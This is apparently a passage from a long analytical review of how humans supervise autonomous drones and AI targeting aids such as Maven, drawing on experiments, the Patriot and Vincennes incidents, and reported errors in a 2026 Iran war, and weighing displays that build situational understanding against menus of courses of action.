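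The researchers sorted the drones' waiting time by whether the operator was already working on the drone's problem, was busy with another drone, or hadn't realised that anything was wrong. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the slower session and 72% in the faster one. One operator left a drone circling for nearly five minutes before realising that it had stopped following its plan. Noticing problems seems to have been the weakest step, and better advice about what to do next would not have helped with problems the operators hadn't noticed.

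The timeline may have made problems harder to notice. People using the passive and active versions stared at it and neglected the map, and many flew drones through marked threat areas. The manual group had to compare the times in their table with a clock on the map screen, so they kept looking at both. A display meant to help supervisors understand the situation can evidently narrow their attention to whatever it shows best.

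Mitchell and colleagues write in their summary that participants using management by exception destroyed more friendly targets, but their detailed results are less clear. These were targets that commanders had removed from the plan during the session. Participants destroyed eight in total, seven of them in the faster session. The manual group destroyed the most, followed by the management-by-exception group, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

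An operator in the manual group had to press a button to fire at a cancelled target, while one using management by exception could make the same mistake by doing nothing. The researchers suspect that overwork and habit caused the manual group's errors and that complacency caused the other group's.

People using management by exception also correctly cancelled 13 attacks. They used the veto box for only five of these. For the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues treat this as a sign that the participants understood the situation. It is also a reason to give supervisors good tools for redirecting a machine, as well as a button for stopping it.

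With three people per version, one unusually good or confused participant could have changed the ranking. The researchers also judged awareness partly by counting missed targets, so awareness and performance were almost certain to correlate. The finding about unnoticed problems is more reliable because it held for all four versions and at both speeds. Mitchell and colleagues thought the most dependable version was the plain timeline, which never had the best score but had no major weakness.

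### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. (Mitchell and colleagues date the deaths to 2004.) Patriot also shot down ballistic missiles in that war, in a fully automatic mode with a human monitoring it. Hawley and colleagues describe the friendly-fire incidents as the downside of this success and attribute them to misclassified tracks, meaning that the system mislabeled aircraft its radar had detected.

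A wrong label can prevent a supervisor from intervening in time. If the system labels an aircraft as an incoming missile and prepares to fire at it, everything seems to be working, so the supervisor has no obvious reason to use the veto. A list of ways to destroy the "missile" would not help. A display meant to explain the situation would help only if it showed more than the label, such as the track's speed, height and course, or a warning that these would fit an aircraft equally well.

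The same label could also mislead an operator in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, though one who couldn't decide would at least hold fire by default.

Hawley and colleagues conclude that effective supervision needs a skilled operator who interacts with the system meaningfully and almost continuously. That is hard to arrange in air defence, where a crew may watch an empty sky for hours and then have only seconds to act.

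### Ukraine and the 2026 Iran war

Reports about recent wars often say that AI "selects targets" without making clear whether a human then approves each attack. In Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian airfields, the operators were in the loop for the attack but could not supervise a drone that had lost its signal. A supervisor can't intervene if commands don't reach the drone, however good the display is.

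One raid doesn't establish how closely crews elsewhere in the war watch their drones, or how often a drone that has lost contact picks a target by itself. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the American bombing of a school in Iran had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This practitioner's judgment does not show how common such mistakes are in Ukraine.

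More is public about the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

The Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the weapon. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Maven presented a commander with options. Maven therefore both helps operators understand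 the situation and offers them options, though it is unclear how often commanders in the war compared several plans or received just one.

By official accounts, the people using Maven were making decisions rather than supervising. A Central Command spokesperson told Manson that AI first screened the data so that human analysts could concentrate on further analysis and verification. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" reviewed every target before anyone ordered a strike. If that is true, there was a human in the loop. Critics mainly question how good the review was. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check each target (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

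Outsiders can't calculate how long each target was reviewed from the pace of the strikes unless they also know how many people reviewed targets and when they started. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 50 officers working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each. Planners may also have checked many of the first day's targets before the war.

### The school in Minab

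On the first day of the war, a missile strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor. Klare puts the toll above 170. US officials have confirmed American involvement to reporters, but the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November.

Accounts differ on AI's part in the mistake. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that intelligence maps did not show that a former part of a military base had become a school, and that the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. Other press accounts, summarised by O'Connor, attribute the mistake to old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance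 on AI. These explanations are compatible, because a program can select a target from a map that a person failed to update.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures behind a strike that hit a school: a missed note from an intelligence analyst, and systems that did not communicate with each other. If so, operators needed help understanding the situation. A menu of weapons and attack routes would have been useless, since every plan on it would have hit the school. A display that put the analyst's note beside the target might have prevented the strike, if somebody had time to read it.

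### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported another mistake from the same war, but this time people caught it. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

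Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board by the time officials examined the report more closely and found the error. The account comes from unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

Humans wrote the request, circulated the report and prepared the operation, so the officials in this story were in the loop throughout, and nobody was supervising an autonomous system. The AI supplied false information rather than options for action. The standard format probably made the error harder to notice by making a chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence. Labeling the claims that came from a chatbot might have prompted an earlier check.

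The officials had time to check, because a boarding party takes a while to arrive. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes a source who complained of "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire. This operation had many humans in the loop and still came close to going ahead.

### If the machine is faster than the reviewer

Supporters of military AI argue that human review takes time that an enemy can use. If both sides have AI systems, the one that waits for a human may lose. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI helps leaders decide faster than the enemy can react. Newsmax reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has argued that an army that needs hours to go from detecting a target to destroying it is obsolete against one that needs seconds.

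The argument is strongest for missile defence. In 2005, Hawley and colleagues thought faster threats had already made automatic help unavoidable. Speed can also save lives without anyone giving up control over strikes. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), written by a US Air Force officer, cites a general's estimate that AI cut the time to send intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

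Critics reply that a rushed reviewer adds little protection. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI may propose targets faster than humans can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House fears approval could become "a mere formality", according to Klare.

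Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of them mistakes, and that a two-minute review of each target would catch 12 of the mistakes while a ten-second review would catch one. Ten officers dividing the work would need three hours and 20 minutes for the longer reviews and about 17 minutes for the shorter ones. The shorter reviews would save about three hours but let through 11 more mistaken strikes.

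People who accept these numbers could still argue either that a reviewer who catches one mistake in 20 is hardly worth keeping, or that the reviewer needs two minutes or the military needs more reviewers. The better answer depends on the consequences of a delay. Three hours is far too long when missiles are approaching a ship, and even two minutes may be too long for a mobile launcher that is about to move. But most buildings will still be there three hours later, so the machine-speed argument is a poor reason to rush the review of a fixed target, unless the attack depends on surprise.

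A rushed approval may be worse than none if people later in the process assume that somebody has checked the target properly. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. Militaries that don't record these results can't tell how many mistakes their reviewers catch, or whether another two minutes would have helped them catch more.

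## Displays that build situational understanding

A reviewer with ten seconds for each target can't do everything that a proper review requires, so designers have to decide what to help with. The case for understanding displays is that people should spend those seconds working out what is going on. It comes from research on firefighters and naval officers, and has three steps:

1. Experienced people under time pressure mostly recognise what kind of situation they are in, and rarely compare options.
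2. Once they understand the situation, the right action is usually obvious.
3. A display should therefore help them understand the situation and leave the choice of action to them.

The first two steps describe how people behave, but the third is about design and doesn't follow from them alone. Experts might skip comparisons only because comparing by hand takes too long. If so, software that compared options in a second could help them more than a better picture of the situation would.

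### Recognition instead of comparison

Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, traces the first step to interviews with fireground commanders, who direct crews at a fire. Klein, a psychologist, expected experience to let commanders narrow their options to about two and compare those, but they insisted that they hardly ever compared options.

Klein's recognition-primed decision model explains how they could still decide well. In the simplest version, a person recognises a situation as a familiar type, and so knows which goals make sense, which cues matter, what should happen next and how people usually respond. For example, a supervisor who has often seen cameras mistake objects for people might recognise drone 4's behaviour as a false detection. The goal is then to resume the search, the cue that matters is the shape in the video, and the usual response is to send the drone back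 to its route. The supervisor also expects the "person" not to react to the drone, and would have to reassess the situation if it waved.

In an unfamiliar situation, people look for more information, or build a story that would explain the events and check it against the facts. They test a possible action by imagining how it would unfold, and change or drop it if they foresee a problem. They may consider several actions, but they judge them one at a time and stop at the first that seems workable, even if a better one exists.

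Klein's main example comes from the Persian Gulf in 1988. An AEGIS cruiser, an American warship with a computerised air-defence system, was escorting an unarmed flagship when two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began circling, closer with each orbit. The lead fighter then locked its fire-control radar onto one of the ships, which would have justified shooting at the fighter.

The commander tried to imagine that the pilots were about to attack, but could not come up with a plausible story, because attackers would not fly in plain view with their radars on, especially when Iran was struggling to keep those radars working. Harassment explained everything the pilots had done. The commander broke the radar lock, sent warnings by radio, told the crew which signs would indicate a missile launch, and decided how close the fighters could come before the ship would fire. The fighters eventually flew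 away.

The commander was trying to work out how likely it was that the fighters were hostile. A textbook decision analysis would have needed that probability, along with the value of each outcome, to compare shooting with not shooting. An aid that compares the two options still needs someone or something to judge the pilots' intentions first, which is probably the best argument for putting understanding before options.

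The example supports the second step less well. Once the commander decided that the pilots were only playing games, it was obvious that the ship should not fire yet, but the commander still had to decide how close to let them come. That limit protected the ship in case the commander was wrong, and setting it well required knowledge of weapons and reaction times. Klein also notes that nobody can say, even with hindsight, whether holding fire was right.

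### What AEGIS officers reported

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) studied a larger set of naval decisions in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewing 31 experienced AEGIS personnel about real problems at sea. The interviews yielded 14 incidents containing 183 decisions, 103 of them about what was happening. The officers made all 103 by matching features to a known pattern or by building a story. They arrived at 95% of their courses of action through recognition and compared several options for only 5%. If the other 80 decisions were all about actions, they compared options about four times.

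These figures agree with the first step, but people who describe an incident long afterwards may forget options they briefly considered and rejected. The figures also don't show whether the officers decided correctly or would have done better by comparing options.

The Navy's rules may also explain why the right action seemed obvious. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report from the same research that officers chose 94% of their actions by recognising which tactic the rules of engagement called for. Whoever wrote those rules had already compared the options. A supervisor without such rules may understand a situation perfectly and still not know what to do. For example, there are 720 ways to assign six drones to six search areas (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and the quickest one won't be obvious however well the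 supervisor knows the valley. The second step is much more convincing for deciding whether to fire than for deciding who goes where.

Recognition also requires knowing many patterns. Klein accepts that generating and comparing options may help novices, who don't know them yet. This could be a serious limitation when people supervise autonomous systems, because even a veteran pilot or air-defence officer is a novice at supervising a new machine that makes mistakes no human would.

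Even experts can recognise the wrong pattern. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) explain in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that an officer with complete data would use about a dozen variables to judge an aircraft, most of which have overlapping values for threats and harmless traffic. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat and one below 10,000 feet is more likely to be, but many aircraft of both kinds fly in between. An aircraft that slows down at low altitude might be doing so to improve its aim or for some innocent reason.

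Suppose that 1,000 aircraft approach a ship and 10 of them are hostile. Nine of the hostile aircraft fly low and ignore the radio, but so do 5% of the 990 harmless ones, or about 50. So only 9 of the 59 aircraft that fit this pattern, or 15%, are hostile. An officer who has met the pattern mainly in training exercises, where it nearly always means an attack, could recognise it instantly, judge the aircraft hostile, and usually be wrong.

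### The Navy's TADMUS display

Two disasters led the US Navy to study such decisions. In 1987 the commander of the USS Stark judged an approaching aircraft harmless and did not engage it. The aircraft attacked, killing members of the crew. In 1988 the commander of the USS Vincennes judged an approaching aircraft hostile and shot it down. It was an Iranian airliner, and everyone on board died. (Morrison and colleagues misdate this to 1986.) Each commander misjudged the aircraft but chose an action that would have made sense if his judgment had been right.

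Researchers in the Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme began by watching experienced officers use existing equipment in difficult simulations. The officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and held on to their first impression of an aircraft after new information contradicted it. The researchers then built a display that reorganised data the ship already had. They chose not to filter the data heavily or automate the decision.

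Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe six modules.

| Module | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Track summary | The selected aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude, and the computer's judgment of whether it was a threat |
| Track history | A graph of the aircraft's past movements, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's |
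| Response manager | A bar for each planned action, running from the earliest to the latest point at which it would work |
| Basis for assessment | The evidence for and against the computer's judgment, and the assumptions needed to accept it |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares marking which features fitted a known threat |
| Track priority list and alerts | The aircraft that needed attention, in order of priority, with the next action due for each |

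The track history and the comparison to normal values were meant to help officers recognise a pattern quickly. The basis for assessment was meant to support the slower work of building a story. For instance, an officer might have to assume that an aircraft carried a weapon before treating it as a threat. Seeing that assumption in writing might prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to check.

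Hutchins and colleagues class all six modules as "status" displays, which inform people about the situation, not "command" displays, which tell them what to do. They concede that the response manager does both. It prompts the officer to act, but it isn't an options display, because its bars are steps in a standing plan rather than alternatives. The priority list also gives the next action. TADMUS was therefore mostly a display for understanding the situation, with some instructions added.

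Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the display with eight expert teams, focusing on the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who makes combat decisions with the commander. Each team worked through four simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft, two using only the usual equipment and two using the new display as well. The officers made the decisions themselves, so the experiment did not test supervision of an autonomous system.

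At set moments, the researchers asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the new display identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a mission. The teams did not clearly differ late in the mission, perhaps because the threats were obvious by then. Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

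Both results are encouraging, but neither shows that better understanding was the cause. The answer to the question about critical contacts was close to what the priority list displayed, so a team could have done well by reading out the computer's ranking. However, the officers looked more often at the upper half of the display, which did not include the list. The timely defence might be due to the response manager, which reminded officers what to do and when. The researchers didn't have the resources to test the modules separately.

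The display did not change how many aircraft the teams warned or illuminated with radar. Morrison and colleagues suggest that officers with a good picture of the situation felt comfortable holding back from provocative steps. That is plausible, but the researchers could also have counted more warnings as a success, because the rules of engagement called for warnings.

Officers rated the display's usefulness at an average of 5.97 out of 7, and needed to ask each other for basic sensor data less often. They thought the basis for assessment module would help them avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft. This module was the most relevant to preventing another Vincennes, but only the officers' opinions support it, because the researchers do not report how often teams attacked harmless aircraft. The researchers also say the display reduced workload but report no measurement of it.

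After the test, the researchers added a map and dropped the comparison to normal values, which officers disliked and did not use as intended. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues later wrote in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (1998) that much remained to be learned about designing such systems and training people to use them.

It is also unclear whether less experienced officers would benefit more or less than experts. Morrison and colleagues thought they might benefit more, because the experts in their study already concentrated on the critical contacts without help. Klein's model gives a reason to expect the opposite, at least from modules that depend on recognition. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned an experiment with officers on a course for department heads, comparing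 eight teams using ordinary equipment with eight that had both the display and several hours of training. This could show whether the combination helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the display.

### Understanding the machine

TADMUS was meant to help officers understand what was happening outside the ship. A supervisor on the loop also has to understand the autonomous system, which can make a bad plan from good information. The US Army report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposes three levels of information about an agent, meaning software or a robot that can pursue goals by itself. It adapts them from Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

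| Level | What the supervisor learns | For drone 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing, intends or proposes | It has left its route to follow a person |
| 2 | Why, and within what limits | Its camera detected a human shape, and mist is keeping it low |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain that is | It can probably follow for nine more minutes |

A display doesn't need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry might need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its expected result. This would be a poor choice for drone 4, because the mistake is at level 2. A supervisor who sees only that the drone is following a person and has nine minutes of battery left has no reason to look at the camera image.

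Chen and colleagues want people to trust an agent as much as its reliability deserves, so transparency should reduce trust when it shows that the agent is unreliable. They also expect more information to add to the operator's workload, although good graphics might limit the increase.

The model guides design but is not evidence that any particular display works. It also covers displays that do more than build understanding. If level 1 contains a proposed action, the display gives the operator a recommendation, and level 2 explains it.

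The Army's RoboLeader experiments tested that combination. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. When trouble appeared ahead, the RoboLeader agent suggested another route, which the participant could accept or reject, so participants were in the loop for route changes. Some suggestions were wrong, and the researchers treated accepting those as a sign of complacency. Different groups saw different amounts of the agent's reasoning.

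In the first experiment, participants had information only about the convoy's current route. Access to the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. But when the researchers added information that made the situation ambiguous, complacency returned, performance fell, and participants' trust matched the agent's reliability less closely. In the second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route, and the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency.

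More reasoning therefore helped only up to a point in the first experiment and hardly mattered in the second. In *Humans and Autonomy*, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) summarise the RoboLeader work as showing that short explanations reduced misuse, while superfluous information hurt performance. Their summary isn't independent confirmation, because it draws on the same group's research.

The remedy also depends on whether the explanations were "superfluous" or "ambiguous". The designer should cut superfluous text, but might do better to resolve ambiguity by adding information. Wright and colleagues lean towards the second view, suggesting that more information about the surroundings may offset some of the harm from confusing explanations. People who can see both routes can check the agent's suggestion for themselves, and may not need its reasons.

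### Experiments with people who only watch

Two studies come closer to supervision on the loop because the vehicles acted without asking permission. But participants could only watch, so the studies offer some evidence about noticing and diagnosing problems and none about intervening in time.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang redesigned their drone display in response to the students' complaints, then showed recordings of simulated missions to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. Each recording lasted about 90 seconds, and each online worker saw one. In two of the recordings, a pair of drones reacted to different events at the same time. Among online workers given minimal explanations, 64% understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% of those given detailed explanations.

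The minimal version was a short label beside each drone, such as "mist detected", with the action taken. The detailed version added a box with operational changes and video frames. The comparison suggests that a display can contain too much, as in the first RoboLeader experiment. But the 78 workers were spread over five recordings, so a handful of people could account for the gap. The two groups also watched different recordings.

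In another recording, a drone needed a human to take control to prevent a crash. The display marked this with blinking text and a blinking icon, and six of the seven experienced participants noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. The simple alarm apparently worked, which matters because unnoticed problems caused most of the delay in the MIT experiment with four drones.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared three interfaces for monitoring a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated drone. One showed four camera views, another switched the screens off and used a vest that vibrated at the point on the body matching each hazard's direction, and the third combined the cameras and the vest. Eighteen people used all three. After about ten quiet seconds, up to three other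 vehicles converged from random directions, and participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order.

The participants then rated their own awareness. The rating technique combines three components:

overall awareness = understanding + attention available − attention demanded

| Interface | Overall awareness, ground | Overall awareness, air | Understanding, ground | Understanding, air |
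|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 21.28 | 15.98 | 4.99 | 4.30 |
| Vest | 23.69 | 21.52 | 5.27 | 4.95 |
| Both | 25.45 | 21.52 | 5.88 | 5.09 |

Overall awareness was significantly higher with the vest, with or without cameras, than with cameras alone. Of the three components of awareness, only understanding differed significantly between interfaces, and it was highest with the vest and cameras together. Self-rated workload did not differ significantly, so adding the vest did not seem to overload anyone.

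The ratings can't establish that the vest helped people understand the situation. The formula subtracts attention demanded, so somebody who knows nothing new gets a higher score if the task feels easier. People whose screens were off had seen none of the hazards, yet they rated their overall awareness higher than people with four camera views rated theirs. They may have known more, or they may have felt confident because three clear vibrations left them nothing to work out. The accuracy of participants' hazard reports could have helped to settle this, but Wang and colleagues do not give it.

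The vest also gave the direction of each hazard directly, whereas people using the cameras had to find it themselves. An arrow on the screen might have raised the ratings just as much as the vest did. The vest was always right, so the study can't show what would happen if it buzzed on the left for a vehicle coming from the right.

### Clear but wrong

In one of the drone recordings, a drone detected a person who wasn't there and began to follow them. Most of the online workers understood what the drone was doing, but on average they answered only 23% of the questions about the state of the mission correctly, compared with 62.5% among people who watched a drone respond correctly to real mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also accepted the false detection.

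Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment can't show this because nobody watched the drones without explanations. The video may also have contributed to over-reliance, since 10 of the 15 comments about difficulty recognising objects in it came from people who watched the false detection. Some of them may have examined the evidence and failed to make it out, which would be over-reliance without automation bias.

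When two drones reported events at once, only about 20% of the online workers said they had looked at both videos. A few relied on the pictures in the explanation box instead of the live video. Those pictures save time, but they are the frames that led the drone to its conclusion, so they are likely to make a mistake look reasonable.

One remedy is to also show the evidence against the machine's conclusion, as the basis for assessment did in TADMUS. Hutchins and colleagues cite a study of Army intelligence analysts in which displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions could reduce the tendency to favour confirming evidence. For drone 4, such a display might show that the "person" is 20 centimetres tall and gives off no heat.

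Listing the counter-evidence for every detection by six drones would overload operators again. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tried to avoid that by showing the detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence was low. This works if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, but it hides the details when a drone is wrong and its confidence is high. In one recording, a drone reported mist in clear air with high confidence, so the display left out the detailed explanation. All seven experienced participants confirmed that the other drone had found a real person, but only two noticed that there was no mist.

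## Displays that offer courses of action

A supervisor who spots a false mist report still has to decide what to do about it, perhaps with five other drones waiting. An options display helps with that decision. The arguments for it are that machines can search more plans than people can, that choosing a plan is faster than inventing one, and that the human still makes the decision.

The first premise is hard to dispute for problems with many combinations. A computer can work out the flying time for all 720 ways of assigning six drones to six areas in less time than a supervisor takes to read one of them. People also overlook whole types of solution. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) quotes an Air Force sergeant who automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when something needs a closer look, although a satellite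 might do the job without endangering a crew.

The second premise depends on what the person would do without the menu. Picking one of three routes is faster than drawing up all three. But Klein's fire commanders and the AEGIS officers seldom compared options, so a menu would have given them more to read. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Endsley's office wrote when she was the service's chief scientist, warns that decision aids make people take longer to decide, often without improving accuracy as hoped. Menus should therefore save the most time on planning problems, where even an expert can't immediately recognise the answer.

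The third premise is true only of the last step, when the supervisor makes the final choice. By then, the software has cut the 720 assignments to the three on the screen, based on its developers' decisions about which options are worth offering.

### From a goal to a menu

Planning software starts with a goal, such as getting a vehicle to a certain place within 20 minutes. It generates plans that would achieve the goal, then scores them on criteria such as time, fuel and the chance that an enemy detects the vehicle. The scores often conflict, as in this pair of plans from research for the US Air Force Research Laboratory:

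| Criterion | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Points for completing the task | 25 | 10 |
| Time | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Fuel | 13 units | 12 units |
| Chance of detection | 50% | 17% |

If a detected vehicle earns nothing, plan A earns 12.5 points on average (25 × 0.5) and plan B about 8.3 (10 × 0.83). But plan B takes less than a third of the time, so a supervisor with a long series of similar tasks would earn about 1.7 points a minute with B and 0.8 with A. Which plan is "best" depends on whether the software ranks them by points or by points per minute, and a supervisor who sees only the top-ranked plan can't tell which measure it used.

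One way to build a menu is to combine each plan's scores into a total and show the plans with the highest totals. These may be nearly identical, for example four routes over the same bridge. Another way is to look for plans that achieve the goal but have different advantages, such as saving fuel, avoiding detection or reducing wear on the vehicle. The second menu gives the supervisor more choice and is less likely to become useless if the bridge is down.

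The simplest display is a table like the one above, but eight plans with four scores each would fill it with 32 numbers. The laboratory's researchers instead used a parallel coordinates plot, which has one axis for each criterion and marks every plan's position on each axis. This lets people see at a glance which plan is quick but uses a lot of fuel.

### One plan, four or eight

Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) used this kind of plot in a game with eight possible plans for each task. They compared four versions of the screen, which showed only the plan worth the most points, the four plans worth the most points, the best plan on each of the four criteria, or all eight plans. The version with a single plan was significantly less effective than the others, none of which was clearly the best.

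This was not a fair test of recommendations. The single plan was always the one with the most points, however slow or risky, so people had good reason to look further. They also had unlimited time to look up details of the plans that the screen left out.

A follow-up experiment had better recommendations and a time limit. One software agent ranked the plans on all four criteria. A second ignored the chance of detection, and the researchers told participants about this weakness. Twelve employees at an Air Force base completed 14 trials each. Twelve of the trials covered every combination of the two agents with screens showing one, four or eight plans. In the other two, participants could switch between screens. In the main trials, they had 30 seconds for each choice and lost 25 of the mission's 480 simulated minutes if they ran out of time.

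| Measure | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Score | With the weaker agent, lower with one plan than with four; no significant difference between four and eight |
| Time to choose | Shortest with four plans, about three seconds longer with eight, longest with one |
| Detections by the enemy | With the better agent, highest with eight plans |
| Self-rated workload | Highest with one plan |

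People took longest with the single plan because they moved the mouse around the screen to call up figures for the other seven before deciding. Across all the screens, they chose the agent's top plan only 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Several said they did not trust either agent, and many wanted to know how much weight the agent gave each criterion.

Every screen also showed the agent's top plan in a line of text, and participants could always choose any of the eight plans. The experiment therefore compared displaying the alternatives with making participants look for them. It does not show that a menu is faster than a recommendation that people can only accept or reject. The researchers thought a single plan might do better if people had other tasks or less time.

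Showing more plans didn't always help either. With the better agent, eight plans led to more detections than four, possibly because the screen was cluttered. Seven participants preferred four plans, four preferred eight, and the last preferred four with the better agent and eight with the weaker one. When participants could switch, they chose four plans more often with the better agent and eight more often with the weaker one, which makes sense because a poor ranking is more likely to leave a good plan out of the top four. They chose the single plan only once.

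Participants were in the loop, since no vehicle moved until they chose a plan. They met the 30-second deadline about 85% of the time. For a supervisor on the loop, the designer would also have to decide what the machine does when the deadline passes without a choice. It could carry out its top plan, which would be management by exception with alternative plans displayed, or it could carry on as before, which would leave drone 4 following the ball. A menu for someone on the loop always has some default, and the supervisor needs to know what it is.

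### How long should a menu be?

The trade-off between choice and reading time is easy to illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose each plan has a 0.6 chance of being acceptable, whatever the other plans are like, and takes five seconds to read. For a menu of *n* plans:

chance of at least one acceptable plan = 1 − 0.4^n

| Plans | Reading time | Chance if plans fail independently | Chance if they share a picture that is wrong a fifth of the time |
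|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 20 s | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 40 s | 0.999 | 0.80 |

Showing a supervisor four plans instead of one makes a big difference. Increasing the number to eight adds less than 0.03 and doubles the reading time. On the ship with a 60-second veto window, reading eight plans would take 40 seconds, leaving 20 for everything else.

The third column overstates the chance that at least one plan is acceptable, because a machine usually bases all its plans on the same picture of the situation, as it did in the menu for drone 4. The last column assumes that this picture is wrong a fifth of the time and that no plan is acceptable when it is, so the chance cannot exceed 0.80 however many plans the machine adds.

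Suppose the supervisor reads four plans and spends the other 20 seconds checking the picture. If the check catches half of the errors in time for the machine to plan again, the picture will be right nine times out of ten, and the chance of an acceptable plan will rise to 0.88. Reading four more plans instead would raise it only to 0.80. In this example, a short menu beside a display that helps people check the machine's picture of the situation is better than a longer menu. But a check that caught only one error in 20 would help less than the extra plans.

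These figures describe the plans offered, not the one the supervisor chooses. A supervisor who can't tell good plans from bad ones and picks at random has the same chance of success with eight plans as with one.

### When people and machines both invent plans

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that people did worse when they and the machine generated options jointly. This is a reason to be cautious about letting operators add their own plans, an obvious remedy when the displayed options might all be unacceptable. Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe the experiment in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* and suggest why people did worse.

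Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and paid penalties for those that reached the centre. Nobody could eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy for deciding which to tackle first. The researchers tested ten ways of dividing the work between the student and the computer, including these four:

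| Version | Who generates strategies | Who selects one | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch processing | Human | Human | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Human | Computer |
| Rigid system | Computer | Human | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Students dealt with fewer boxes when they and the computer both generated strategies than when they generated strategies alone and the computer helped carry them out. Kaber and Endsley suggest that sharing the work overloaded the students. They had to read the computer's ideas, think of others and compare the two sets while the boxes kept moving. The MIT researchers gave a similar explanation for the trouble people had planning drone schedules with a computer.

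Planning ahead also distracted people from what was happening. In some trials the automation failed three times, for a minute each time, and the students had to take over. Students who had been lining up boxes in advance took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes.

Joint generation was worse on some measures but not all. The fewest boxes reached the centre in the rigid system and in a version where the human and computer both generated strategies but the computer selected one. A designer who cares mainly about missed threats might therefore judge joint generation differently from one who counts completed tasks.

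The rigid system is the closest of the ten to a plain menu. Students performed about as well with it as with supervisory control, where the computer also made the selection. They scored higher on the SAGAT comprehension questions in versions that did not leave the selection entirely to them. This counts against the idea that choosing from a menu will keep a supervisor engaged. In this task, choosing seems to have taken attention that the students needed for watching the boxes.

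However, the automation failed by stopping rather than by proposing bad strategies, so the experiment can't show whether operators who choose from a menu are better at catching a bad plan than operators who watch the machine choose.

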